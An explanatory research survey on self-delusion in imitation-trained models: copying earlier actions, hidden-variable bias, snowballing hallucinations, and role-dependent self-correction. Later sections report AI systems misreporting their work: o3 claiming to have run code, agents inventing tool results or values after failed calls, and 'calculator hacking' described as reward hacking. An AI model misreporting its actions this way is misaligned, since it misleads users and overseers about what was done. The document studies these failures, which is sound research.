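Some larger models repeat their actions too little. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a temporary failure such as a dropped connection, the right response in these tests was to repeat the call, so a model that copied its previous action would have done well. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Deleting the failed exchange badly impaired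 the Llama models' decisions about when to stop, so advice based on very small models may not apply to larger ones.

Stronger models still repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, on questions that required searching for information. When the model chose one step at a time, it repeated a call with the same arguments in 30% to 45% of tasks, and in 67% when the search tool was less reliable. When it planned all its calls in advance, the rate was 2% to 6%.

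These figures don't distinguish copying from reaching the same conclusion again. A model given the same question and no new information may choose the same search whether or not its context includes the earlier one. Gumaan's neutral acknowledgement would separate the two explanations, but measuring the corrective gain requires the probabilities a model gives to its tokens. No published test has applied this method to the most capable models.

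### Errors that return through an agent's memory

Some agents store records of finished tasks to guide new ones, so an earlier action can influence later ones even after it has left the context. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that it should always look for a mug in the first cabinet, and stores this as a rule. It follows the rule in later tasks, and the records of those tasks show it going to the first cabinet. Even if someone deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from the records.

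Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on three benchmarks with three open models. Agents that kept only the raw records succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks on average. Those that kept only inferred rules succeeded in 49.0%, and those that kept both in 49.3%. The best method stored the raw records, wrote fresh guidance for each task when needed, then discarded it, and succeeded in 59.9%. In a separate comparison, storing the guidance instead of discarding it lowered Llama 4 Scout's success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%.

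The experiments are good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but the evidence for the full cycle is weaker because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. An agent might also repeat a mistake because the tasks are alike, as Pipis and colleagues' model did at its junction.

If the cycle does occur, it is closer to the feedback that Spencer and colleagues describe than to copying. The agent's records come from its own behavior, but it treats them as evidence of what works. In the example, the records contain no searches of other cabinets, so the agent can't learn from them that the rule is wrong.

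### A shortcut that training creates

In all these cases, the model sees its own earlier actions. During pretraining, it sees the writer's earlier words instead, and these can also mislead it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Bachmann and Nagarajan, demonstrates this with a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives the center, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the graph's connections, and must write the path from the center to the goal.

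Only the first step outward is difficult, because the center has several exits and each later node has a single connection leading onward. A simple way to find the first step is to start at the goal and follow the connections back to the center.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each node from the correct earlier part of the path, so it can get every later node right by looking up the connection that leads out of the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. An induction head, or something like it, could do the lookup.

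Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing about planning from the later nodes. Only predicting the first node still requires it to trace the path back from the goal, and if one step of the tracing is wrong, the answer is usually no better than a guess. If a model has to combine five operations and there are ten candidates for each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible combinations, and the model gets no sign of progress until it finds the right one.

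Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 such graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or 1/d of the time for a graph with d arms. When given a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

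Two changes to training support this explanation. Training the models to write the path backward from the goal removed the hard first choice, and accuracy rose sharply. Teacherless training replaces the correct earlier nodes in the input with a meaningless placeholder, so the models can't use the shortcut. Models trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, including the first step, but in most cases they couldn't even fit the training examples.

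#### How close is this to the brake light?

The demonstrator's knowledge of the route determines both the previous node and the next one, much as the pedestrian determines both the brake light and the braking. In both cases, the learner fits the recordings by using the trace of an earlier action. But the shortcut for the route is a correct rule, because on any arm the previous node leads to the next one, even if someone else chose the arm. It does harm by using up the training signal the learner needed to learn the first choice.

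The failure is also easier to detect. On a path of five nodes in a graph with five arms, a model can predict four nodes perfectly but the first step only 20% of the time. It then completes only 20% of paths, although its average accuracy per node is 84%. Checking the first step separately on held-out examples reveals the problem. The brake-light rule, by contrast, predicts nearly every held-out frame correctly. The star-graph failure is therefore better described as a failure of learning than as causal confusion.

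#### Is the shortcut the whole problem?

Later work has reproduced the failure several times. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked the order in which a model learns the nodes and found that its accuracy on the first step stays at chance on new graphs while it memorizes its training examples.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the shortcut by training models to give only the first node. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when given examples in its prompt, with written reasoning turned off. Planning without written steps is therefore hard to learn even when there is no shortcut. This agrees with the second half of Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, because a model that has learned the shortcut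 also has only the first node left to learn from.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, instead trained models to predict several future tokens at once. On a star with two arms, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. On a tree that branches at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work, ordinary next-token training began to succeed, which confirms that the shortcut does harm. But predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, so the shortcut isn't the only obstacle. The benefit varied by task. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at once, but on an arithmetic puzzle it rose only from 60% to 65%.

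Other changes to training help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state. The model solved every star graph tested, including some that models trained to predict several tokens failed to solve. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), a model solved longer graphs by first writing down a subgoal.

Writing out the plan may be the most practical remedy for today's language models. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the goal before answering, and after only 20 training updates the models learned to solve graphs that required looking 20 steps ahead. Reasoning models can write out a plan, but most pretraining text gives a writer's conclusions without the plan behind them.

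## What goes wrong when the writer knew something the model cannot see?

Besides the writer's plans, pretraining text often leaves out what the writer saw, remembered or looked up. A hidden variable is a fact that influenced the demonstrator, here the writer, but is missing from the record.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives an example from driving. Drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down on icy days, even where they can't see the ice. A self-driving car learns from recordings of these drivers but doesn't get the forecast. In the recordings, high speed is good evidence that there is no ice, because the drivers knew the forecast. If the car happens to drive fast and treats its own speed as the same kind of evidence, it will infer that there is no ice and keep driving fast.

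This is self-delusion. Unlike in de Haan and colleagues' brake-light example, the true cause of the driver's action isn't in the input at all.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues use a game to explain the problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. Recordings of the games show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

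Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, and a the number of the box that the player opens. In half of the recordings, a = 1, so a model that imitates the expert opens box 1 with probability ½. This choice is fine, since the model has no way to know where the prize is. The error comes when it predicts what it will find in the box.

Suppose the model opens box 1 and conditions on this as if the expert had done it. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, so Bayes' rule gives

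P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

It follows that P(prize | a = 1) = 1. The same calculation gives 1 for box 2. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opens, but half the time it finds a frog.

The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention. The model chose without knowing θ, so its choice says nothing about θ, and P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) is still ½. The prediction is then

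P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The same difference appears in any task with a hidden variable. After an action a and an observation o, the probability of each possible value of θ is proportional to one of these products:

- Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- Intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The two products differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the hidden fact were θ. This term belongs in the calculation when the expert acted, but not when the model did. Both products include the last term, for the observation, so a model can learn about θ from the results of its actions, but not from having taken them.

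### Does later evidence correct the mistake?

The prize game ends after one action, so Ortega and colleagues used a slot machine with five arms to study a longer task. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose that the model first pulls arm 3 and wins nothing:

| | If arm 3 is the best | If one particular other arm is the best |
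| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the expert pulls arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability that arm 3 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of all three (conditioning) | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Product without the expert's choice (intervention) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

There are four other arms, so conditioning gives arm 3 a probability of 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015), or 33%. Intervention gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15), or about 8%. A pull that pays nothing should lower arm 3's probability from its initial 20%, but conditioning raises it. This is because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while an arm is only three times as likely to pay nothing if it isn't the best.

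More failures make the error larger. After five pulls of arm 3 in a row with no payout, conditioning gives an 89% probability that arm 3 is the best arm, but the correct figure is about 0.1%.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each method, and labeled the best arm as arm 1. With conditioning, one run pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it gave a reward only five times. Another pulled arm 2 in 14 rounds, and the third settled on arm 1. With intervention, all three runs tried several arms and pulled arm 1 in at least four of the last five rounds.

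Six runs are only an illustration, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran similar games for 2,000 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials. In one version, the expert pulled the best arm 80% of the time, and the feedback on each of the learner's pulls was wrong 30% of the time. The conditioning learner picked an arm at random in the first round and then kept pulling it, so it did no better than chance. This happened because the expert is 16 times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, while negative feedback is only about 2.3 times as likely if it isn't. Each pull that gets negative feedback therefore still multiplies the odds that the arm is the best, compared with any other, by about seven.

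Swamy and colleagues call this latching. It looks just like the copycat problem, but their learners calculated the probabilities exactly from the rules of the game, so neither a shortage of data nor a weak network can explain it.

The intervening learner also starts with a guess. In each round, it in effect draws one arm at random, according to the current probabilities, and acts as the expert would if that arm were the best. This strategy is called Thompson sampling. It works because only the payouts change the probabilities, so an unlucky guess doesn't influence the next one.

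### A conversation of four words

Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a language model in a conversation of four words. The user writes the first and third words, the model writes the second, and the model then has to predict the fourth. θ now stands for anything the people in the training conversations knew that isn't in the text. The two calculations are:

- Conditioning: P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)
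- Intervention: P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The term for x₂, the model's own word, should drop out, but the terms for the user's words should stay because the user may know θ.

For example, suppose a restaurant is equally likely to serve tacos or burgers, and the model can't tell which. A customer writes "Menu?", the model writes "Tacos", and the customer, who can see the menu, writes "No". In the training conversations, employees gave the answer and were right 99% of the time. Customers objected to 5% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. These invented numbers illustrate how much the extra term matters. If the model conditions on its own answer, the probability that the restaurant serves tacos is still 85% after the customer's objection. If it treats the answer as an intervention, the probability is 5%. A conditioning model would therefore probably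 keep answering tacos. If employees were never wrong in the training conversations, no objection could change that model's prediction.

Ortega and colleagues didn't test this on a language model. They also point out that it is hard in practice, because the model has to treat x and do(x) as two different symbols, though they look the same in the text. With three words that can each take two values, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. If each word can also be either an observation or an intervention, there are 4³ = 64, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each. Animal brains may have a way to make this distinction. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

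Ordinary pretraining text has no such label. The chat formats used in post-training mark which turns are the model's, but this can help only if the model also learns that the author of those turns may not have seen the menu.

### Why doesn't a better predictor solve the problem?

A conditioning model is correct about its training data. In the recordings of the five-armed machine, an arm that the expert has just pulled without success is the best one 33% of the time. Training rewards the model for predicting this frequency, so a larger model or more recordings will only bring its prediction closer to 33%.

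Vuorio and colleagues confirmed this by training a network on the five-armed machine, with new expert recordings generated for every update so that it could never run out of data. Its predictions closely matched the exact conditioning formula. When it acted for itself, it did much worse than the expert and about as badly as the formula does.

They then hid information from the imitator in three simulated control tasks. In a moon-landing game, for instance, they sometimes swapped the left and right engine controls and told only the expert when. Behavioral cloning performed much worse than an identical imitator that received the hidden information, again with unlimited recordings.

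The recordings alone can't solve the problem because they fit more than one causal explanation. In a magic version of the prize game, opening a box would make the prize appear there. The recordings would look exactly like those of the ordinary game, with a prize in every opened box. But P(prize | do(a = 1)) is 1 in the magic game and ½ in the ordinary one. A learner with only the recordings can't determine which probability is right, however many recordings it has.

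Training cannot simulate the learner's own choices by switching between recordings, even if the data contain every possible sequence. Suppose the learner chooses a different action from the expert in one recording, and training continues with another recording in which an expert did choose it. Ortega and colleagues explain that the expert in the second recording may have chosen differently because θ was different, so the learner would see the consequences of an action in a situation that isn't its own. One solution, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, is to ask an expert who knows θ what they would do after each of the learner's own actions.

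More data doesn't help when a cause is hidden, as Spencer and colleagues concede. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues write in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that a larger model doesn't help either. Their main example is a stock trader with private information whose trades always make a profit. A model trained on these trades predicts a profit from any trade it makes itself.

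Their example for language models is less convincing. A model that has no information about who wrote a research paper generates "Maxwell", then treats that output as evidence that Maxwell is the author. But the author of a paper is usually public, and a larger model trained on more text is more likely to produce the right name, even if it isn't in the prompt. Scale therefore helps with facts that appear in the training data, but not with facts that don't, such as what a doctor saw on a particular scan this morning.

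### When does the bias disappear?

The bias disappears when the context reveals the hidden variable. If the prompt includes the restaurant's menu, θ is known, and the model's own statements add no information about it. Conditioning and intervention then give the same prediction, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes. Ortega and colleagues expect the bias to be negligible in many practical domains, because the observations contain nearly all the relevant information.

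Partial evidence has to outweigh the false evidence from the model's own actions. In the five-armed game, an unsuccessful pull doubled the odds that the arm was the best one, because the model's own choice multiplied them by 6 and the missing payout only divided them by 3. If the expert were less reliable, and pulled the best arm 40% of the time and each of the others 15%, the model's choice would multiply the odds by only about 2.7. The missing payout would still divide them by 3, so a failure would count slightly against the arm, as it should.

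Vuorio and colleagues varied both kinds of randomness and found that the conditioning formula matched the expert only if the expert's choices were more random than the machine's payouts. Swamy and colleagues found that a small difference in either quantity could decide whether the learner eventually matched the expert or failed, and they warn that this makes the problem hard to predict.

The best demonstrators can therefore be the most dangerous to imitate. If the same holds for text, a model should be more prone to self-delusion when writing in the style of an encyclopedia than in the style of a forum where people often guess wrong, because an encyclopedia's statements are stronger evidence about the facts.

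Watching for longer doesn't always help an imitator infer a hidden variable. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to a car horn, when the recordings contain only video. Each horn is unrelated to the last, so the imitator can't use earlier events to infer the next one.

In one special case, a learner can recover the correct interventional policy from recordings alone. Vuorio and colleagues prove this for recordings that are infinitely long, keep θ fixed throughout, and each contain every combination of situation and action infinitely often. In the five-armed game, the learner could then count how often each arm pays out in each recording, separately from how often the expert pulls it. When it acts, it would compare its own results with those payouts and ignore the expert's choices. This requires a different method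 from ordinary next-token prediction, and real documents fall far short of the conditions. A medical report, for example, describes a scan once and doesn't show what would happen after every possible misdescription.

#### When is a longer history enough?

A learner that doesn't know θ may be able to work it out from what has happened so far. Swamy and colleagues prove that this works under three conditions:

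- The history eventually reveals enough about θ.
- Early mistakes don't do permanent damage.
- The learner trains on situations that its own actions brought about, which is on-policy training.

The learner then does as well as the expert on average over a long enough run, although it may do badly at the start. The guarantee for behavioral cloning is much weaker. The bound for on-policy training depends only on the error that remains in the long run, multiplied by a measure of how hard it is to recover from a mistake. The bound for behavioral cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones that the learner can't avoid while θ is unknown. Swamy and colleagues also prove that this bound can't be improved in general. On some tasks, a learner's error on the expert's recordings shrinks to zero as each recording goes on, yet the learner never catches up with the expert when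 it acts for itself.

The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the four-legged Ant. In each run the robot had to move at a randomly chosen target speed, which the expert knew. The learner on HalfCheetah could see only whether it was going too fast or too slowly, while the learner on Ant received the target speed only at step 200 of 1,000.

The researchers trained learners by behavioral cloning and by DAgger, using either the current situation alone or the last five steps as input. The longer input lowered the average reward of behavioral cloning on both robots, even though it contained useful information about the target. DAgger showed no such sharp drop. When Ant's target became visible at step 200, every learner got better at predicting the expert's actions, and the DAgger learners improved most.

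These experiments support the theory but don't isolate self-delusion. DAgger also shows the learner how to recover from its mistakes, which would help even if nothing were hidden. The results are averages over only four training runs, and five steps is a short history. The exact calculations for the slot machine are better evidence for the mechanism.

### The perfect-predictor objection

A strong objection to applying all this to language models is that a model that predicts human text perfectly would, when writing by itself, produce documents with exactly the same distribution as human documents. It would sample each token with the probability that people would write it after the preceding text. By the chain rule, the product of these probabilities is the probability that people would write the whole document. An essay published by Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues more generally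 that repeatedly sampling from a predictive model and adding each result to the prompt produces sequences that follow the learned distribution.

This model conditions on its own words at every step, which it must do to match the human records. In the prize game, the expert opens box 1 and finds a prize in half of the recordings, and opens box 2 and finds a prize in the other half. A conditioning model that writes both the choice and the result will reproduce these proportions exactly. If it treated its choice as an intervention, half of its records would end with a frog, which never happens in the human records.

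The objection is correct about text that a model writes without any outside input. Self-delusion gives no reason to expect such text to look less human, and a test that compares collections of text, such as MAUVE, couldn't detect it. People write x with probability P(x | θ), so their text depends on the facts, while the model writes x with probability P(x) regardless of θ. The overall frequency of each text is the same in both cases, so the difference shows only when something else depends on θ.

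#### Replies and tool results

If a base model writes both sides of the restaurant conversation, its imaginary customers will object as rarely as customers did in the training data, which is about 6% of the time with the invented numbers above. Real customers have seen the menu, and the model's answer is wrong half of the time, so they will object in about 48% of conversations. The model encounters objections eight times as often as employees did, and interprets them as if an employee had given the answer.

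A programmer who opens a file by name usually knows that the file exists, but an agent may make up a plausible name and then take its own choice as evidence that the file exists. This self-delusion should rarely last long, because a "file not found" error is much stronger evidence than one missing payout from a slot machine. A search that finds nothing is more ambiguous. An agent that treats its own query as an informed person's query may conclude that the search tool is unreliable, when in fact the document it is looking for was never written.

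#### Truth

The model's text can also be false, even when nobody replies. Suppose the context leaves three possible facts, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that human writers always know the right one and state it. A perfect predictor states each fact as often as people do, and with the same confidence. But its choice is independent of which fact is true, so if the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, its statement is correct with probability

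Σpᵢ² = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

The writers are right every time and the model is right 38% of the time, though no statistic of the text alone distinguishes their text from the model's. If the model writes a document with three independent facts of this kind, all three will be right only about 5% of the time. Always stating the most probable fact would raise the model's accuracy on each one to 50%, but its text would no longer have the human distribution. More knowledge would help more, since a model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would be right about 82% of the time when it samples a statement.

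The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* explains where the unjustified confidence comes from. If h is the hidden information, the model's distribution is P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h). Sampling from this is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random from P(h), then writing as if that value had been observed. Requests for missing information are also only as frequent in the model's output as in the human writers' text, and those writers seldom needed to ask. According to the post, nothing warns the user that the model has guessed h.

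The post extends the argument to differences in ability. A person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator. A model that imitates this person but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, even though its input contains the whole problem. The hidden variable is the result of the person's mental calculation. Conversely, a model with more knowledge than its demonstrators will ask unnecessary questions.

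A related problem has appeared in post-training with on-policy self-distillation, in which a model writes an answer and a copy of the model that has seen the solution acts as its teacher, token by token. *DOPD* (2026) reports that when only the teacher or only the student had the extra information, performance improved slightly, then got worse as the student concentrated its probability on too few options. Giving both the information removed the mismatch, but the gains were smaller than without any extra information. *DAPD* (2026) also attributes the harm to the difference in information rather than the teacher's quality, because the harm shrank when both received the same information.

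The effect isn't universal. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this method, describes a study in which the extra information lowered thinking models' performance by up to 17% in relative terms but helped instruction-tuned models. The students in these experiments trained on their own output, so the results are about models showing confidence without knowledge, not about models drawing inferences from their earlier words.

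False statements can arise without self-delusion. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the speaker argues that pretraining provably encourages false statements. The paper of the same name adds that they persist because most tests reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Treating past actions as interventions wouldn't prevent the first false statement, because Thompson sampling also begins with a guess. A model that guesses "Maxwell" shows self-delusion only if the guess then makes it more confident that Maxwell wrote the paper.

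## Do language models take their own statements as evidence?

If writing a guess makes a model more confident in it, the model should then defend the guess, even with claims it would otherwise reject. It should also report having looked something up or run a calculation when it hasn't, because people who write such sentences usually have. Researchers have found both behaviors, but each can have other causes. One way to separate the possible causes is to check whether a model reacts differently when someone else makes the same claim.

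### Defending the first word

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. Each question asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before doing any work. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%. Both models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. In a new conversation, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%.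 Zhang and colleagues call this pattern snowballing.

GPT-4's behavior here resembles the game with the prize and the frog. People who write that a number isn't prime have usually found a factor, so in human text the statement is good evidence that a factor exists. GPT-4 made the statement without having found a factor, then supplied one, as would be expected in human text.

The 87% may overstate how much GPT-4 knew. The check questions were about false claims, so the right reply was nearly always "no", and a model inclined to say "no" would have done well. The models may also have learned from example answers to give a reason after every verdict, whether or not the verdict raises their confidence. Zhang and colleagues didn't test what the models would do if someone else had given the wrong verdict.

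Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it rejected when asked separately. Current reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they should less often give a wrong answer first and then justify it with false claims, but a mistake in their reasoning can still lead to further false claims.

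*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls an error a delusion if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in its correct answers. When asked to reflect, models reaffirmed these errors more often than other errors. Despite the name, this isn't evidence of self-delusion, because a model that learned a falsehood from its training text would be confident in it before writing anything, and would repeat it.

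### The same claim from a different speaker

Chat software labels each message with a role, such as user, tool or assistant. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) used these labels to test whether a model's reaction to a false claim depends on who seems to have made it.

The researchers inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the part of a model's solution marked as its own thinking. They kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting it, then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the false claim verbatim as a message from the user, a result from a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. The score was the share of 30 tasks in which the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

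| Model and subject | Claim only in the model's own thinking | Claim repeated in the most effective outside role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% (user) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, math | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, math | 77% | 93% (user or memory; not a significant rise) |

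In 10 of the study's 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one outside role significantly raised the correction rate, and the largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Not every role had this effect; when the false claim came from the calculator, Llama's correction rate on math rose only from 0% to 3%.

Repeating the claim might have helped just by drawing attention to it. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated it within the model's own thinking, which raised Qwen2.5-72B's correction rate by only 7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Putting the claim inside a meaningless tag raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and labeling it as system memory raised it to 70%. Part of the effect therefore comes from having any visible boundary, and the label adds to it. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors hardly helped, and two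 of the three warnings lowered the rate.

However, the models often calculated the right final answer without mentioning the false step, and the role didn't significantly affect how often the final answer was right. The main experiment therefore measures whether a model points out an error, not whether it relies on the error.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring reliance. Chen and colleagues took math problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and added a false claim. When the claim appeared in the model's own thinking, the model adopted it in its final answer about 83% of the time. When the claim came from an outside role, this happened at most 3.3% of the time, no more often than when no claim was added. The 83% figure is hard to reconcile with the many correct final answers in the main experiment, and it comes from one model on one subject. Adding a sentence that told the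 model to treat its memory as true and not to check it raised adoption of outside claims from 3.3% to 70%.

#### Is this what self-delusion predicts?

Language models take their own statements as evidence only in part. Qwen2.5-72B trusted its own claim far more than the same claim from an informed user. If it had simply treated its own words as an informed person's, it would have trusted both equally.

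Human text may explain the difference. Authors usually delete their mistakes before anyone else sees them, so they seldom reject their own previous sentence in writing, but people often reject each other's claims. A good predictor of text would therefore predict that a false step will go uncorrected when the same author continues and draw an objection when another speaker takes over. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the difference to post-training, which they think gives models much practice in responding to other speakers but little in rejecting their own thoughts. They didn't test base models, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

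Models don't always favor their own statements. Chen and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2026), who found that most instruction-tuned models give more weight to a user's statement than to an assistant's when the two are about the same thing. Models may favor their own claims only when the claims are part of their reasoning, or when they can easily check them.

Reasoning models showed less of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 identified the false claim every time, although each condition had only 10 to 13 tasks. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that wrong answers earlier in a conversation stopped causing new errors once the models used thinking.

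### Believing in a request that nobody made

Reasoning models can still defend a false belief if it is about the task itself. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the internal state of six open reasoning models so that they processed a request about one subject as if it were about another, without changing the text of the request. For instance, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone reasoned about quarks and wrote a haiku about a quark.

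When told to quote the request word for word, the models named the false subject in 47 of 48 combinations of model and subject. For the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99% of the haikus were about the false subject. Warnings hardly helped, and even when one named the true subject, the models wrote about that subject alone less than 5% of the time.

Some models wrongly attributed the contradiction to the user. When the warning named the true subject, 46% of one 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces contained a false account of what the user had done, for example that the user had first asked for one subject and then corrected themselves. In a few follow-up conversations, a specific correction from the user fixed the output, but the model's reasoning still described the user as having changed their mind.

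These models were explaining away evidence against a false belief, as self-delusion predicts. But the belief came from the experimenter, not from anything the models had written. When Ou instead put the false request into ordinary text, the same warning did correct the model. This suggests that a belief is easier to correct when it exists only in the text, so the 99% isn't an estimate of how strongly models resist correction of their own statements. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Ou leaves open whether the most capable models would behave the same way.

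### Reports of things the model never did

In April 2025, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often wrote that it had run Python code, though it had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it wrote that it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user pointed out that a number it had given as prime wasn't prime, it attributed the error to a copying mistake.

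A person who gives a long, exact number has usually calculated it with a tool, so "I ran it in Python" is a likely continuation. Transluce also noted that the software removes o3's reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asks how o3 got an answer, it therefore has no record of its reasoning, but the wording of its earlier answer suggests that a calculation took place.

#### Inventing the tool's reply

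Agents can also invent the results of tools they do have. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported results from a tool it had never used.

Gurram traces this largely to the software around the model. The software didn't stop the model after a tool call, so the model could write the call and a final answer in the same output. The software then accepted the answer and never ran the call. A human-written record of such a task contains a call, a result and an answer, so a model that writes all three is continuing the document plausibly. The mistake is presenting the made-up result as real. Software that stops the model after each call and inserts the real result should prevent most of these cases.

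#### When a tool returns nothing useful

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) set up tool calls that went through but never returned a usable value. The questions were about things like the balance of a fictional bank account. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of cases, nearly always by stating a value that the tool's reply didn't support. It sometimes invented the value and sometimes passed on corrupted text as the answer.

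The rate depended on how clearly the tool's reply showed the failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
| --- | --- |
| A server error or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", but the reply was cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

This fits the idea that clear feedback overrides the evidence from a model's own action, while ambiguous feedback doesn't. But the tool's "OK" is itself misleading, so a model could take it at face value without inferring anything from having made the call. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the "OK" from the effect of making the call.

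Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when an added sentence instructed the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. This may work for the same reason that snowballing does harm. Once the model has written that the retrieval failed, it is unlikely to go on to state an exact balance. The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment committed to an answer before working through the problem, whereas this instruction makes the model check the tool's reply first.

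#### Are the newest models more honest?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two tests of this behavior, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. Training can therefore greatly reduce the behavior, but these ratios come from deliberately difficult tests and don't show how common it is in everyday use.

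Researchers have measured how often some false reports occur in everyday use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. One problem they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. Before looking at the real figures, they had used a simulation to predict the rate, and got 1.7 per 100,000.

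Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how training scores the model. The model makes a false report about its own actions, but not mainly because it imitates better-informed people.

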